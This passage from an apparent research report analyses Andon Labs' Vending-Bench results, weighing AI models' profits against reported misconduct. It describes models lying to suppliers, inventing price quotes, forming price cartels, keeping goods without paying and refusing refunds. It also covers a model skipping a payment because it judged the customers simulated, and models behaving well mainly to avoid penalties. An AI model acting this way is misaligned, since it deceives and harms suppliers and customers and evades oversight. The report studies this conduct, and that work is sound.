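Models that behaved better did not consistently earn less, which suggests that misconduct is not necessary for high profits. The next table combines the solo balances with the conduct Andon Labs reported, mainly in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A dash means the published accounts do not cover the point.

| Model | Solo balance | Lies to suppliers | Price cartels in the Arena |
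|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | In all six games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | None |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | None | Varied |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule excludes ordinary memory errors. By this standard, only two models in the table did not lie to suppliers, the ones with the highest and lowest balances.

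Andon Labs already publishes a Pareto front for the solo test, plotting balance against the cost of running the model. GPT-6 Sol does well on it because it earned 93% of Astra's balance for $104 in fees per run, compared with Astra's $810. If the second objective were few lies instead of low cost, Astra would dominate every other model in the table. That could change if the objective covered other conduct, such as keeping goods without paying for them or selling stock after promising to withdraw it, both of which GPT-6 Sol did.

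Andon Labs saw fewer cartels with Claude Opus 4.8 than with Opus 4.7, and none of the earlier model's lies or attempts to control competitors. Opus 4.8 also earned much less than Opus 4.7 in the solo test and lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. At first glance, these results suggest that good conduct reduces profit.

Most of the reported causes have little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and in the Arena it kept charging more than its competitors after sales had stopped. It did much better when Andon Labs reduced how much it reasoned, possibly because it had to condense its memory less often.

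Weak negotiation is the only one of the causes that could result from honesty. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and invented quotes may have helped. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. As in the negotiation studies, most of what the buyer gained by lying came from the seller.

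GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena without such lies. It quoted real prices to suppliers and refunded every customer who asked, whereas Opus 4.7 refunded nobody. In a later round against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to fix prices, though it had taken part in price cartels in earlier tests. It earned about $3,400 less than Opus 4.7 in the solo test, so its Arena result does not mean that it was the better operator in general.

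Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in the five games of that round, yet it ranked last by balance. Fable 5 also did considerably worse than Opus 4.7 in the solo test, where it had nobody to collude with, so the result does not prove that collusion lowers profits.

The newest models' results are another reason to doubt that cartels are necessary. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times. It earned $1,947 less than Opus 5 in the solo test, but its refusal to collude cannot explain the difference, because that test offers no opportunity for collusion. When Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four Arena games together, none of them colluded. Their average balances were $8,094, $10,530 and $7,930, about 50% more in total than the three models in the July round reportedly earned. The models in the two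 rounds differed in skill, so the increase does not measure the effect of avoiding cartels.

All these comparisons rest on few runs, with five or six behind each solo average and four to six games in each Arena round. Andon Labs also tested Fable 5 in other business simulations, where it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time.

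### Instructions, penalties and simulated customers

Like M3-Bench, Vending-Bench tells models to maximise their own score, which may lead them to treat lies and cartels as acceptable tactics. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which an explicit instruction not to coerce others reduced every tested model's worst behaviour. Rerunning the Arena with a clear ban on lying and price-fixing would show how much of the misconduct comes from the profit instruction.

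The Arena also lacked enforcement. Agents could report one another to management, but according to TechRepublic, every report received the same automatic reply and management never intervened. This matters because some models seem to behave well mainly to avoid punishment. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, its reasoning usually mentioned possible penalties, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave ethical reasons. A model concerned mainly with penalties might behave better under a real regulator and worse once it learned that nobody was enforcing the rules.

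Models may also behave differently because they know the customers are not real. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were part of the simulation. At other times, it called price-fixing unethical "even in a simulation" but later pursued it anyway. Petersson, who heads Andon Labs, argues that such awareness is not a good enough excuse. According to Inc. Russia, he says people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has established that current models can.

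TechFeed reports that, in Anthropic's own assessment, Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among the company's recent models. That assessment used standard audits, while the Arena combined a profit target, rivals and weak oversight, so a model could do well in one and badly in the other.

Andon Labs has since started a real-world test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Profit is still the measure of success, but a model that ignores a refund request now takes money from a real customer.
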